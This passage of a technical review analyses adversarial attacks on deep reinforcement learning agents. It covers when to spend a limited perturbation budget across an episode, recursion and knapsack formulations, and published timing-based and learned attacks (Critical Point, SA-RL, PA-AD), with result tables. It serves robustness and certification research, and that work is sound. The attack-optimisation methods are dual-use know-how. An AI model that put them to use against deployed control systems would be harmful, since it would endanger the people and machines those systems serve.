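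Under uniform allocation, every perturbation has size 0.1, which is too small to change any action, and the agent still scores 200. An adversary who uses perturbations of size 0.3 can cause 11 wrong actions within the budget, since 11 × 0.3² = 0.99. Front-loaded allocation attacks the first 11 steps, and the agent scores 189. The adversary's best allocation attacks all ten late steps and one routine step, reducing the score to 89. A threshold rule that attacks only the late steps reduces it to 90.

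Front-loaded allocation therefore does a tenth of the damage that the same budget could do. If the ten valuable steps came first, however, front-loaded allocation would be the best attack and would also leave 89.

The next table changes how large a perturbation the adversary needs, again with B = 1.

| Needed at routine steps | Needed at late steps | Uniform | Front-loaded | Late steps only | Best attack |
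|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 200 | 189 | 90 | 89 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 200 | 189 | 156 | 156 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 200 | 189 | 189 | 189 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 200 | 189 | 200 | 189 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |

When changing the action at a late step takes a perturbation of 0.5, each change uses a quarter of the squared budget, so the adversary can change only four late actions. At 1.0, changing one late action uses the whole budget, and the agent loses 11 points, no more than it would lose from changes to 11 routine steps. At 1.1, the adversary cannot change any late action, so it does no damage if it saves its budget for those steps. In the last row, the budget is large enough to change every action, and all three allocations leave the agent with no points. Only the threshold rule does less damage, because it skips steps it could have attacked.

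The kind of budget also matters. If changing an action takes a perturbation of 0.3 at every step, an adversary with a per-step budget of 0.1 can't change any action, and the agent scores 200. An adversary with the ℓ1 budget of 10 from the earlier table can change 33 actions, and its best attack lowers the score to 67.

### When timing matters

The timing of perturbations can matter only if steps differ in how much return a wrong action loses or in how large a perturbation is needed to cause one. A difference in the required perturbation size is enough on its own. Suppose the right action earns 2 points at each of 100 steps, and the adversary needs a perturbation of 0.1 to change the action at any of the last ten steps and 0.3 at any other step. Front-loaded allocation changes 12 actions and leaves a return of 176, while the best attack changes 20 and leaves 160.

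The budget must also be scarce, but not so small that the adversary can do nothing. The table uses the original example, with 0.3 needed at every step, and varies B.

| Budget B | Uniform | Front-loaded | Best attack | Advantage of best over front-loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 199 | 189 | 10 |
| 1 | 200 | 189 | 89 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 156 | 56 | 100 |
| 2.9 | 200 | 77 | 7 | 70 |
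| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An experiment at a single budget could therefore find a large effect of timing or none, with the same agent and the same attacks.

Smoothing noise can make uniform allocation more damaging than front-loaded allocation. Without noise, a perturbation of 0.1 has no effect if the agent changes its action only at 0.3. With noise of σ = 0.2 in the direction of the perturbation, the agent makes the mistake 7 per cent of the time even without an attack, and a perturbation of 0.1 raises this to 16 per cent. In the original example with B = 1, the smoothed agent scores about 187 without an attack, 182 under front-loaded allocation, 168 under uniform allocation and 135 under the best allocation. The noise also reduces the advantage of the best attack over front-loaded allocation from 100 points to 47.

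A small perturbation raises the chance of a mistake roughly in proportion to its size, but uses budget in proportion to the square of its size. Applying a perturbation half as large at four steps therefore uses the same budget as applying the full one at a single step and, if the steps are alike, does about twice the damage. The attack that Kumar and colleagues ran on smoothed agents searches only for perturbations large enough to change the agent's choice on average over the noise, so it never tries spreading the budget in this way.

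### The additive case as a knapsack problem

For an agent without noise, the example is an instance of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. Let v_t be the return the agent loses through a wrong action at step t, and m_t the smallest perturbation that causes it. The adversary chooses a set A of steps to

maximise Σ v_t over the steps in A, subject to Σ m_t² ≤ B².

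A natural rule is to attack the steps with the greatest loss per unit of squared perturbation, v_t/m_t², until the budget runs out. In the original example, this ratio is 122 for late steps and 11 for routine ones. If the late steps require a perturbation of 0.5, their ratio falls to 44. At 1.0 it falls to 11, about the same as for routine steps, so saving the budget for late steps no longer helps the attacker.

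The rule can miss the best set of steps when its choices leave part of the budget unused. Suppose B = 1 and only three steps matter. Attacking the first lowers the agent's score by 40 points and needs a perturbation of 0.6, while attacking either of the other two lowers it by 50 points and needs 0.7. The first step has the highest ratio, so the rule selects it, which leaves enough budget for only one of the others and gives a total loss of 90 points. Attacking the other two instead uses 0.98 of the squared budget and lowers the score by 100 points. The error is never larger than the loss from attacking the first step that no longer fits, so it matters little when the budget covers many steps.

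The λ_Q rule ignores m_t, which is harmless only if every step needs about the same perturbation.

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) set a different limit, on the number of steps attacked. An adversary may attack at most Γ of an episode's L steps, and chooses both the steps and the perturbations to minimise the expected return. Without the limit, there are 2^L ways to choose the steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 steps. Lin and colleagues call the problem difficult to solve, especially because each observation depends on earlier ones. They replace it with a rule that attacks when the agent's preference for its best action over its worst exceeds a threshold.

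In the additive case, such a threshold would be optimal under a limit on the number of attacked steps, provided the adversary measured losses correctly and knew in advance which threshold lets through Γ steps. Every attacked step uses the same amount of the budget, so the best set consists of the Γ steps with the largest losses. Lin and colleagues instead measure the agent's preference between actions, which is only a proxy for the loss.

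### When actions affect later states

In most games a wrong action also changes what happens next, so the loss at one step depends on what the adversary does at other steps. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) concludes that an attacker with limited influence over a machine-learning system therefore needs a rule that assigns an attack to every state the system might reach, rather than a single best attack. The attacker can find this rule by solving its own decision process.

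With an episode budget, that rule must also depend on how much budget is left. Let V_t(s, b) be the lowest expected return the adversary can force from step t onwards, when the true state is s and the remaining squared budget is b. After the last step it is zero. Before that,

V_t(s, b) = min over δ with ‖δ‖² ≤ b of E[ r_t + V_{t+1}(s′, b − ‖δ‖²) ],

where r_t is the reward at step t and s′ the next state, both of which follow from the action the agent takes when it observes s + δ. For a smoothed agent, the expectation also covers the noise. Working backwards from the end of the episode gives V_1(s, B²), whose average over the starting states is the agent's true worst-case return.

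If the agent chooses deterministically from a list of actions, the adversary only needs to consider the smallest perturbation that causes each action, because a larger one with the same effect leaves less budget. The minimum is then taken over a handful of actions, each requiring a certain amount of the budget.

The recursion accounts for the benefit of saving budget for later steps. In the 100-step example, attacking the first routine step reduces b from 1 to 0.91, which is still enough for all ten late steps, so the adversary gains 1 point without losing any later. Attacking a second routine step would reduce b to 0.82, enough for only nine late steps. The adversary would gain 1 point now but lose 11 later, so it saves the remaining budget for the late steps.

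It also accounts for the risk that the game ends before the valuable steps. If the game had only a one-in-ten chance of continuing past step 90, saving the budget would lower the agent's score by 12 points on average, and spending it at the start would lower the score by 11. If the chance were below one in 11, the adversary would do more damage by spending the budget on routine steps.

### Why greedy rules can fail

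Q-values don't account for later attacks, which corresponds to a remaining budget of zero in the recursion. An attack that ranks actions by Q-values therefore leaves out the damage it could do with later perturbations.

In a hypothetical driving game, the agent first chooses between an inland road, which earns 100 points without interference, and a cliff road, which earns 99. The adversary has a budget of B = 0.5 and can make the agent take the cliff road with a perturbation of 0.4. There, a perturbation of 0.3 sends the car over the edge before it has earned anything. On the inland road, the worst mistake the adversary can cause loses the agent 5 points.

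The two perturbations use up the budget exactly, since 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.5², and together they reduce the return to 0. An attack with a threshold of λ_Q = 2 does not perturb the choice of road, because the Q-values differ by only 1 point, so the agent stays inland and scores 95. An attack with a threshold of zero would change the road and then cause the crash, so spending early does far more damage here than saving the budget.

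In CartPole, one wrong push rarely ends the episode, but it may tilt the pole enough to make the next wrong push much more harmful. Waiting also reduces the damage an adversary can do. An agent that falls at step 20 loses 180 of its 200 points, whereas one that falls at step 180 loses only 20. An adversary should therefore wait until the pole is easy to topple, but not for long. If the budget is enough to bring the pole down early, front-loaded allocation may be close to the best attack. The adversary has less reason to hurry in one-round Pong, because losing the point lowers the agent's score by the same amount whenever it happens.

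### Theory of adversaries limited over an episode

The idea of including the remaining budget in the state predates the work on certified agents. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) study a decision maker who knows that the estimated rewards and transition probabilities in each state may be wrong. Earlier work usually assumed that every state could take its worst values at once, which led to overcautious decisions. Mannor and colleagues instead let an adversary deviate from the estimates at most D times in an episode.

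They prove that a backward recursion solves this problem. For each state and number of deviations left, the adversary either follows the estimates and keeps all its deviations or uses one on the most harmful deviation available, whichever does more damage overall. Excluding the time needed to find the worst single deviation, the running time grows linearly with each of the number of steps, D and the number of actions, and at most quadratically with the number of states.

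An attack on a trained agent is a simpler version of the same problem, because the agent's policy is already fixed and only the adversary makes choices. Misleading the agent at one step counts as one deviation, since it replaces the usual reward and next state with those of the wrong action.

Mannor and colleagues also allow deviations of different sizes, each of which uses budget in proportion to its size. They solve this version approximately by rounding the remaining budget to a grid. The same method works for an ℓ2 budget, which adds up the squares of the sizes instead.

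Rounding costs can bound the true worst case in a game with a finite number of states. Rounding every cost up understates what the adversary can do with its budget, so the resulting return is at or above the true worst case, while rounding down gives a return at or below it. In the original 100-step example, a grid with steps of 0.04 rounds the cost of 0.09 up to 0.12 or down to 0.08. The adversary can then force eight or 12 wrong actions, giving returns of 112 and 88, on either side of the true 89. A grid with steps of 0.01 gives the exact answer.

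The recursion works because the adversary can react to events. Mannor and colleagues give the example of a state that can lead to either of two others, when the adversary has one deviation left. An adversary who can react waits to see which state comes up and attacks there, while one who must commit in advance has to pick one of the two. If each state comes up half of the time and an attack on either lowers the return by 10 points, the decision maker loses 10 points to the adversary who reacts and an average of 5 to the one who commits.

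The committed adversary is weaker but harder to plan against. Mannor and colleagues prove that finding the best policy against it is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. The recursion can treat each possible future separately, but an advance commitment makes them depend on one another.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes k-rectangularity, a generalisation of rectangularity in which the adversary's remaining options must form one of at most k sets, whatever has happened so far. A limit of D deviations satisfies this with k = D + 1, since between 0 and D deviations can be left. An ℓ2 budget can leave any amount between 0 and B², so it satisfies the condition only if the remaining amount is rounded to one of finitely many values. With an arbitrary constraint linking the states, even computing the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard.

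### From small problems to trained agents

The number of states, more than the budget, makes the recursion infeasible for most trained agents. A CartPole agent that acts on a single observation takes four numbers as input. With 50 grid values for each, there are about 6 million states, and with 100 levels of remaining budget the adversary needs about 625 million values for each of the 200 steps. This calculation is large but probably feasible. If the grid is too coarse, the values will be somewhat wrong, but the resulting attack can still run in the real simulator, and its average return there is a valid attack return.

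Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report such a calculation. It would be infeasible for the CartPole agent with five observations, because the recursion must track all 20 inputs, including earlier perturbations and noise, and the same grid would have about 10³⁴ states. The grid would be even larger for the Atari games, where a single frame has 7,056 pixels.

For larger problems, researchers train the adversary by reinforcement learning, with the agent's losses as its reward. Theory supports this approach for per-step budgets. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) proves that the best adversary against a fixed policy solves an ordinary decision process and never needs to randomise. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) develops a method for learning such an adversary. An adversary with a per-step budget cannot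 save unused budget for later, but it still has to plan, because a wrong action by the agent now may lead to a state where later attacks do more damage.

The same approach can be used with an episode budget by adding the remaining budget to what the adversary observes. *Less is More* (2024) trains an adversary against self-driving policies with a related limit, a maximum number of attacked steps per episode. The trained adversary attacked only about three times per episode, far below the limit, so the limit barely constrained it. A learned adversary may also settle on a poor strategy, so the return under its attack cannot be taken as the true worst case.

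Planning only a few steps ahead is an approximation that takes less computation. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) does this for an adversary who changes the agent's actions instead of its observations. The attack runs a copy of the environment for the next H steps, computes a perturbation for each, and scales the sequence down to fit a budget B. It applies only the first perturbation, subtracts its size from the budget, and plans again for the steps that remain. As printed, the algorithm moves the copy forward with the agent's unperturbed actions, so the plan doesn't include the states to which the attack itself would lead. It can account for a valuable step coming up, but not for a perturbation that would lead the agent into a dangerous state.

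Lee and colleagues compare their planned attack with a short-sighted one that may use B/H at each step. This is the equal share of an ℓ1 budget, and their algorithm subtracts the size of each perturbation from the budget, not its square. Concentrating on one step out of ten therefore allows a perturbation 10 times as large, compared with about 3 times under an ℓ2 budget, so their results may overstate how much timing would help an attacker with an ℓ2 budget. In Lunar Lander, the advantage of planning ahead first grew with the budget, then shrank as both attacks approached the most damage they could do, much as in the 100-step example.

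## Experiments on choosing when to attack

Researchers began comparing ways to time attacks on trained agents in 2017, four years before policy smoothing. Most of their experiments measure how few steps an attacker needs to perturb to ruin an episode. Good timing greatly reduces that number. Its benefit under an ℓ2 budget for the whole episode is harder to estimate, because most of these studies do not report the total size of the perturbations.

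### The first timing rules

The attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) perturbed every observation. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) asked whether an attack could succeed by perturbing fewer. Their Pong agent learned through A3C, a training method that gives the agent a probability for each action and an estimate of the return it can expect from the current state, called the state's value. Each perturbation changed every pixel by 0.001, in the direction that made the agent's preferred action less likely.

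Kos and Song first perturbed every tenth frame, about 125 frames per game, which was not very effective. They then perturbed a frame only when the estimated value was above 1.4, reasoning that the agent was close to scoring at those moments. This meant perturbing about 120 frames per game and did far more damage. They show the returns only as curves.

The two attacks have nearly the same total perturbation size and perturb nearly the same number of frames. Each frame has 42 × 42 pixels, so each perturbation has an ℓ2 size of about 0.042. The total for a game is about 0.46 under the value rule and 0.47 when every tenth frame is attacked.

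But the choice of moment may not explain the whole difference. The value probably stays high for several frames at a time, so the value rule perturbs runs of consecutive frames. An attack on every tenth frame gives the agent nine unperturbed frames to correct each mistake. When Kos and Song filled those gaps by reusing the last perturbation, the attack worked as well as one that computed a new perturbation for every frame. Perturbing runs of the same length at random times would have been a better baseline for the value rule.

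A high state value also does not always mean that the agent's action matters. In Pong, once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the agent is certain to score whatever it does.

Lin and colleagues used the agent's preference between actions instead. For an A3C agent, whose policy π gives each action a probability, the preference in state s is

c(s) = max_a π(a | s) − min_a π(a | s).

The attack perturbs the observation whenever c(s) is at least a threshold β, so with β = 0 it attacks at every step. For a deep Q-learning agent, Lin and colleagues first turn the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to e^Q.

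At each attacked step, the adversary searches for a small perturbation that makes the agent take its least preferred action. The search stops once the largest change to any pixel is below 0.007, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lin and colleagues attacked A3C and deep Q-learning agents in five Atari games: Ms. Pacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25 per cent of the steps lowered the return as much as attacking all of them. The paper again shows the returns only as curves. The A3C agents were harder to attack in most of the games, but not in Pong.

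This result shows that three quarters of the attacks were unnecessary, but it does not show that the attacker had to choose the remaining quarter carefully. Lin and colleagues did not compare their method with attacks on a random 25 per cent of the steps. If attacking every step is far more than is needed to bring the score to its minimum, a random selection might do nearly as well.

Preference can also be a poor measure of how much return the agent would lose by taking the wrong action. For two actions whose Q-values differ by d, the softmax preference is (e^d − 1)/(e^d + 1). A difference of 1 point gives 0.46, while differences of 8 and 88 points both give more than 0.999. In CartPole, the rule could therefore treat a serious mistake and a disastrous one almost identically. An A3C agent's action probabilities are not measured in points, and the agent may assign a probability near 1 to an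 action that is only slightly better than the alternatives.

### Predicting the damage

An attacker who can save and restore a simulator's state can measure the loss directly. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) runs the agent up to step t and records the discounted reward over the next h steps. It then returns to step t many times, perturbs the agent's next n actions each time, and averages the reward. The difference between the unperturbed reward and this average is the step's "true criticality".

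*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaces the simulator with a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Its Critical Point Attack uses the model to predict the state the agent would reach M steps later without an attack. It then makes the same prediction for every sequence of N wrong actions, letting the agent act normally afterwards. If one of these sequences changes a danger score by more than a threshold Δ, the attack carries it out. Otherwise it repeats the calculation at the next step.

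The attacker has to design the danger score for each task. In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, the score is the car's distance from the centre of the road. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player must keep a ball from falling past a paddle, the score is the distance between ball and paddle, multiplied by the probability that the ball is falling.

The attack works only if the threshold Δ is neither too low nor too high. If it is too low, the adversary uses its few attacks on the first moment that looks slightly dangerous. If it is too high, a suitable moment may never come. The thresholds that worked ranged from 9 to 56 in Pong and from 23 to 43 in Breakout.

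The Antagonist Attack, the second method of Sun, Zhang and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary and needs no danger score. At each step, the adversary decides whether to attack and which wrong action to steer the agent toward, up to a limit of N attacks per episode. In the printed algorithm, it observes the state but not how many attacks it has left, so it cannot become more selective when few remain, as the best adversary sometimes would.

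The table shows how many steps each method had to attack to cause a similar drop in return. The last column shows results for Lin and colleagues' rule, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues ran it.

| Environment | Critical Point | Antagonist | Preference threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Breakout | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| TORCS | 1 | not reported | about 80 |

The Atari figures seem to cover a single point or life rather than a full game. In Pong, six steps made up 9 per cent of the total, which implies only about 67 steps.

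In the TORCS comparison, the strength of the agent's preference for an action was a poor guide to when to attack. The preference rule tended to attack while the car was driving straight, when the agent earned more reward and strongly preferred its action but had room to recover from a mistake. The Critical Point Attack tended to strike near a corner, where one wrong turn of the wheel could cause a crash. The preference rule needed about 80 of the episode's 400 steps to do as much damage as the Critical Point Attack.

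Part of the advantage comes from the choice of action. The preference rule always aims for the agent's least preferred action, while the Critical Point Attack compares the predicted results of all the wrong actions and picks a sequence that does enough damage. To isolate timing, Sun, Zhang and colleagues would have had to make both attacks choose actions the same way.

They also ran the Antagonist Attack on simulated robots. It needed one attacked step to reduce the return significantly in Hopper, two in Inverted Pendulum, three in Walker2d and five in HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah is the only one of the four in which a fall does not end the episode, so a brief attack cannot cut off the remaining reward. They did not compare these results with those from another way of timing the attacks.

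### Comparisons with the same number of attacks

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) kept the number of attacks fixed and changed only their timing. The agents control a team of soldiers in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each attack forces one soldier to take a harmful action, then over the next three steps does the same to the teammates most likely to help it. A neural network predicts how much an attack starting at each possible time would lower the team's Q-value, and attacks are more likely to start when the predicted drop is largest.

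In a battle between two teams of eight marines, the full attack cut an undefended team's win rate from 98 to 11 per cent. An attack with random times, targets and actions cut it only to 69 per cent, but the difference between the two attacks includes the effect of choosing better targets and actions. In a separate test, Lee, Hwang and colleagues kept their method for choosing targets and the total number of attacks, and replaced only the planned times with random ones. Attacks at the planned times did more damage in both battles tested, though the size of the difference is shown only in a chart.

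The StarCraft attack replaces actions, so its perturbations have no size to add up. But Lee, Ghadai and colleagues limited the size of the changes to an agent's actions in the comparison of planned and short-sighted attacks described earlier. In Lunar Lander, with a budget of 3 for every five steps, only the planned attack lowered the return. With a budget of 5, both attacks clearly lowered the return, but the planned attack lowered it much more.

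The budget is renewed every five or ten steps, so the adversary can't save it for a much later step. Some of the planned attack's success may also come from making a large change early in each window rather than from choosing good moments. If all five steps in a window looked equally promising, the short-sighted attack would use a fifth of the budget at each, while the best-performing version of the planned attack would use more than 40 per cent at the first step and less at each later one.

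Lee, Ghadai and colleagues also tested a version that concentrated its budget on fewer steps. It did less damage, which they attribute to the agent having time to recover between attacks. In Lunar Lander, for example, the concentrated attack often turned off the engine that slows the descent, but the agent could restart it in time. The two versions may not have used the same total budget, however. In one plotted episode, the concentrated attack stopped after about 30 steps while the other continued.

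*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compares three adversaries that use different timing rules to block the signal from a controller to a machine. While the signal is blocked, the machine keeps repeating the last command it received. Each adversary's budget is its total blocking time, and the paper measures how much blocking it needs to cause a crash. The periodic adversary blocks in short bursts on a fixed schedule. The greedy one blocks for as long as it can whenever the last command is about to make the machine less stable. The third uses reinforcement learning to learn when to block and for how long.

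The greedy adversary blocked 93 to 100 per cent of the time, so it comes close to front-loaded allocation. The table shows the average seconds of blocking in episodes that ended in a crash, for reinforcement-learning controllers that send new commands at different rates.

| Machine | Average time between commands | Periodic | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.09 s | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
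| CartPole | 0.20 s | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| CartPole | 0.32 s | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Quadrotor | 0.11 s | 0.60 | 1.56 | 1.07 |
| Quadrotor | 0.21 s | 0.64 | 1.85 | 1.24 |
| Quadrotor | 0.26 s | 0.92 | 1.83 | 0.65 |
| Pendulum | 0.28 s | 1.55 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Pendulum | 0.40 s | 1.99 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| Pendulum | 0.38 s | 2.57 | 1.05 | 1.13 |

Against the third CartPole controller, the learned adversary needed less than half as much blocking as the greedy one. In one episode, it waited about a quarter of a second while the pole drifted, then blocked until the pole fell. The greedy adversary started blocking immediately, used twice as much blocking and took slightly longer to make the pole fall. On the pendulum, waiting did not help, and the learned adversary also blocked almost continuously.

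The learned adversary did not always find the best schedule. Against two of the quadrotor controllers, the periodic bursts needed about half as much blocking as the learned adversary did, although results for these two controllers varied widely between training runs. Haroon and colleagues suggest that the bursts happened to match the rhythm of the controller's commands. They also point out that their reward encouraged the learned adversary to block near the balanced position, where blocking may do little. Comparisons with a learned adversary can therefore understate the value of good timing.

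The second CartPole controller is a weaker test than the others, because it dropped the pole in 31 per cent of episodes even without an attack.

Some recent studies of sparse or "temporal" attacks do not test the choice of when to attack. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, includes attacks on every n-th frame. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies the attack frequency and finds that even infrequent attacks lower the return significantly, and more frequent ones lower it further. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes each perturbation depend on earlier ones but limits its ℓ2 size separately at every step, so the attack cannot save its budget for later steps.

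### Counting steps and measuring size

If each perturbation stays the same size, their total ℓ2 size grows with the square root of the number of attacked steps, so attacking a quarter of the steps halves the total. The next table applies this conversion to the results above.

| Comparison | Attacked steps | Reduction in total ℓ2 size at equal perturbation size |
|---|---|---|
| Preference threshold and every step, five Atari games | 25% and 100% | 2 times |
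| Critical Point and preference threshold, Pong | 2 and 6 | 1.7 times |
| Critical Point and preference threshold, Breakout | 2 and 5 | 1.6 times |
| Critical Point and preference threshold, TORCS | 1 and about 80 | about 9 times |

The last column also shows how much larger the better-timed attack's perturbations could be before it used as much ℓ2 budget as the other attack. In Pong, the Critical Point Attack makes two perturbations and the preference rule makes six, so the Critical Point Attack would use more budget if each of its perturbations were more than 1.7 times as large as each of the preference rule's. Sun, Zhang and colleagues do not report the sizes. They generate the perturbations with a method that searches for a small change, but they state no upper limit.

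Attacks at critical moments may well require larger perturbations. In Pong, for example, the certified radii in *CROP* grow as the ball approaches the agent's paddle. The preference rule selects steps where the agent strongly prefers one action, and changing that action will often take a larger perturbation. Counting attacked steps leaves out this difference in size, so it tends to overstate how much an attacker with an ℓ2 budget would gain from good timing.

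The perturbations can also add up to more than a useful certificate could cover. Lin and colleagues' agents receive four frames of 84 × 84 pixels at a time. Changing every pixel by 0.007 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of about 1.2, so attacking 250 steps of a 1,000-step game could give a total ℓ2 size of up to 19. To keep B/σ at 2, the smoothing noise would need a standard deviation of more than 9, on pixels that range only from 0 to 1. The actual total may have been much smaller, since the step count and the limit per pixel only give an upper bound.

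These studies also address a different question from why the gap exists. Lin and colleagues found that attacking fewer steps can do the same damage as attacking every step, whereas the attack shortfall depends on how much more damage an adversary could do with the same budget. If attacking every step already minimizes the return, better timing reduces the number of steps attacked but cannot lower the return further.

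The attacked agents had no certified returns and added no smoothing noise to their observations. Such noise would particularly hinder an attack that relies on one or two steps. Suppose an attack needs two wrong actions in a row, and each perturbation is just large enough to make the wrong action as likely as the right one. With independent noise at the two steps, the attack succeeds only a quarter of the time. If the adversary pushes each observation one standard deviation of the noise (σ) past that point, the success rate rises to about 71 per cent, but the perturbations use more of the budget. The benefit of choosing when to attack may therefore be much smaller on certified agents than on the undefended agents tested.

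## Stronger attacks with the timing held fixed

Several of the timing experiments changed both when the adversary attacked and which mistake it aimed for. A per-step budget ε helps to separate the two, because the adversary can't save unused budget for later. If two attacks with the same ε leave the same agent with different returns, the difference must come from the choice of perturbations, and the weaker attack misses the worst case by at least that much.

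A per-step budget fixes how the perturbation budget is divided across steps, although the adversary can still plan ahead. Most researchers who use per-step budgets set ε as an ℓ∞ limit, so the adversary can change each number in the observation by at most ε.

### The worst action now and the worst outcome later

Early attacks treat each observation as a separate problem. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, describe the simplest version, which changes the observation in a single step in the direction that most increases a measure of error. Some attacks use this kind of search to make the agent's preferred action less likely, and others to change its action as much as possible. The attacks by Kumar and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues search for the action with the lowest Q-value.

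The game with the cliff road showed that attacks based on Q-values can miss the worst outcome, and this can happen even when the adversary has no budget to save for later. Suppose an agent would score 100 without an attack, and the adversary can make it take either action A, with a Q-value of 60, or action B, with a Q-value of 80. After A, no permitted perturbation changes what the agent does, so it scores 60. After B, a permitted perturbation at the next step cuts the score to 5. An attack that picks the action with the lowest Q-value chooses A, while one that plans ahead chooses B and brings the score down to 5 with the same budget at both steps.

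*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* calls attacks of the first kind myopic. It sorts the existing ones into four types and proves that each can miss the strongest adversary. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that perturbations compound over an episode, which does not happen when a classifier labels separate images.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example without a neural network. An agent crosses a grid to reach a target worth 1 point and loses 1 point each time it visits a trap. The adversary can shift the agent's observed position by one cell. The best adversary keeps the agent away from the target and repeatedly sends it into a trap, even though the agent's policy is optimal when there is no attack.

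The result was similar for two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, which earn reward by moving forward. An earlier attack could stop them, which left a small positive return. Zhang and colleagues trained an adversary to plan ahead, and it made the robots run backwards, so their returns became negative.

### When the agent's own values mislead the attack

Many attacks rely on the agent's critic, the network that estimates values during training. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* gives several reasons these attacks can fail. The critic may be inaccurate, or its estimates may vary erratically with small changes in the input, which leaves the search for a perturbation without a useful direction.

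Agents trained with PPO, a common method for controlling robots, present a further problem because their critic estimates only the value of a state, not the value of each action. The attack therefore searches for the observation with the lowest estimated value, which may not lead the agent to choose a worse action. For example, if a CartPole pole is leaning slightly to the right, the attack might make the lean look larger. The estimated value drops, but the agent still pushes the cart to the right, which is the correct action.

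The same paper proposes the Robust Sarsa attack, which trains a new Q-network by running the fixed agent. A penalty stops the network's estimates from changing sharply when the action changes slightly. On the walking robot Walker2d, an ordinary PPO agent scored 4,620 without an attack, 4,589 under an attack that used the agent's own critic, and 914 under Robust Sarsa with the same ε. The critic attack therefore left the score at least 3,675 points above the worst case, and none of that gap came from the timing of the perturbations.

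The critic attack can even help the agent. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on a Walker2d agent trained to resist perturbations, the average return rose from 4,487 to 4,875.

Robust Sarsa corrects the values but remains short-sighted, because the new network also estimates returns without later attacks.

### Learning the adversary

To plan ahead under a per-step budget, the adversary can use the recursion for an episode budget but drop the remaining budget b, since unused budget doesn't carry over to the next step. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* proves that applying this simpler recursion repeatedly converges to the exact answer, though this is practical only if there are few enough states to list. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) still treats the attacker's problem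 as a decision process of this kind.

For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train a neural network as the adversary. The network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the program clips to the permitted range. The adversary learns only from the agent's rewards and doesn't need access to the agent's weights. If the agent has a memory, the adversary has one too. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings against each agent and reported the lowest return. Later papers call this attack SA-RL.

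SA-RL has difficulty with images because the adversary must learn how to change thousands of pixels at once. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* therefore proposes PA-AD, an attack that divides the work between a "director" and an "actor". The director learns by reinforcement which action to push the agent towards next, choosing from at most 18 in an Atari game. The actor then uses ordinary gradient search to find the permitted perturbation that most strongly favours that action. If the agent's actions are continuous, the actor brings the agent's action as close as it can to the director's target.

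The paper proves that the best director with a perfect actor does as much damage as any adversary within the budget. In practice, the director may not learn the best plan, and the actor's search may miss a perturbation. The actor also needs access to the agent's network, which SA-RL does not.

For agents with a fixed list of actions, PA-AD differs from the attacks in Kumar et al. and Wang et al. mainly in how it chooses the target action. It learns the choice from whole episodes, while those attacks pick the action with the lowest Q-value.

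### Returns under simple and learned attacks

The table compares attacks on the same eight PPO agents, with results averaged over 50 episodes. ε is the same across each row. Training penalized the "robust" agents for changing their actions when the observation changed slightly. The MAD attack changes the agent's action as much as possible.

| Agent | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
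|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Hopper, robust | 3,705 | 2,710 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Walker2d, ordinary | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| Walker2d, robust | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| HalfCheetah, ordinary | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| HalfCheetah, robust | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
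| Ant, ordinary | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Ant, robust | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |

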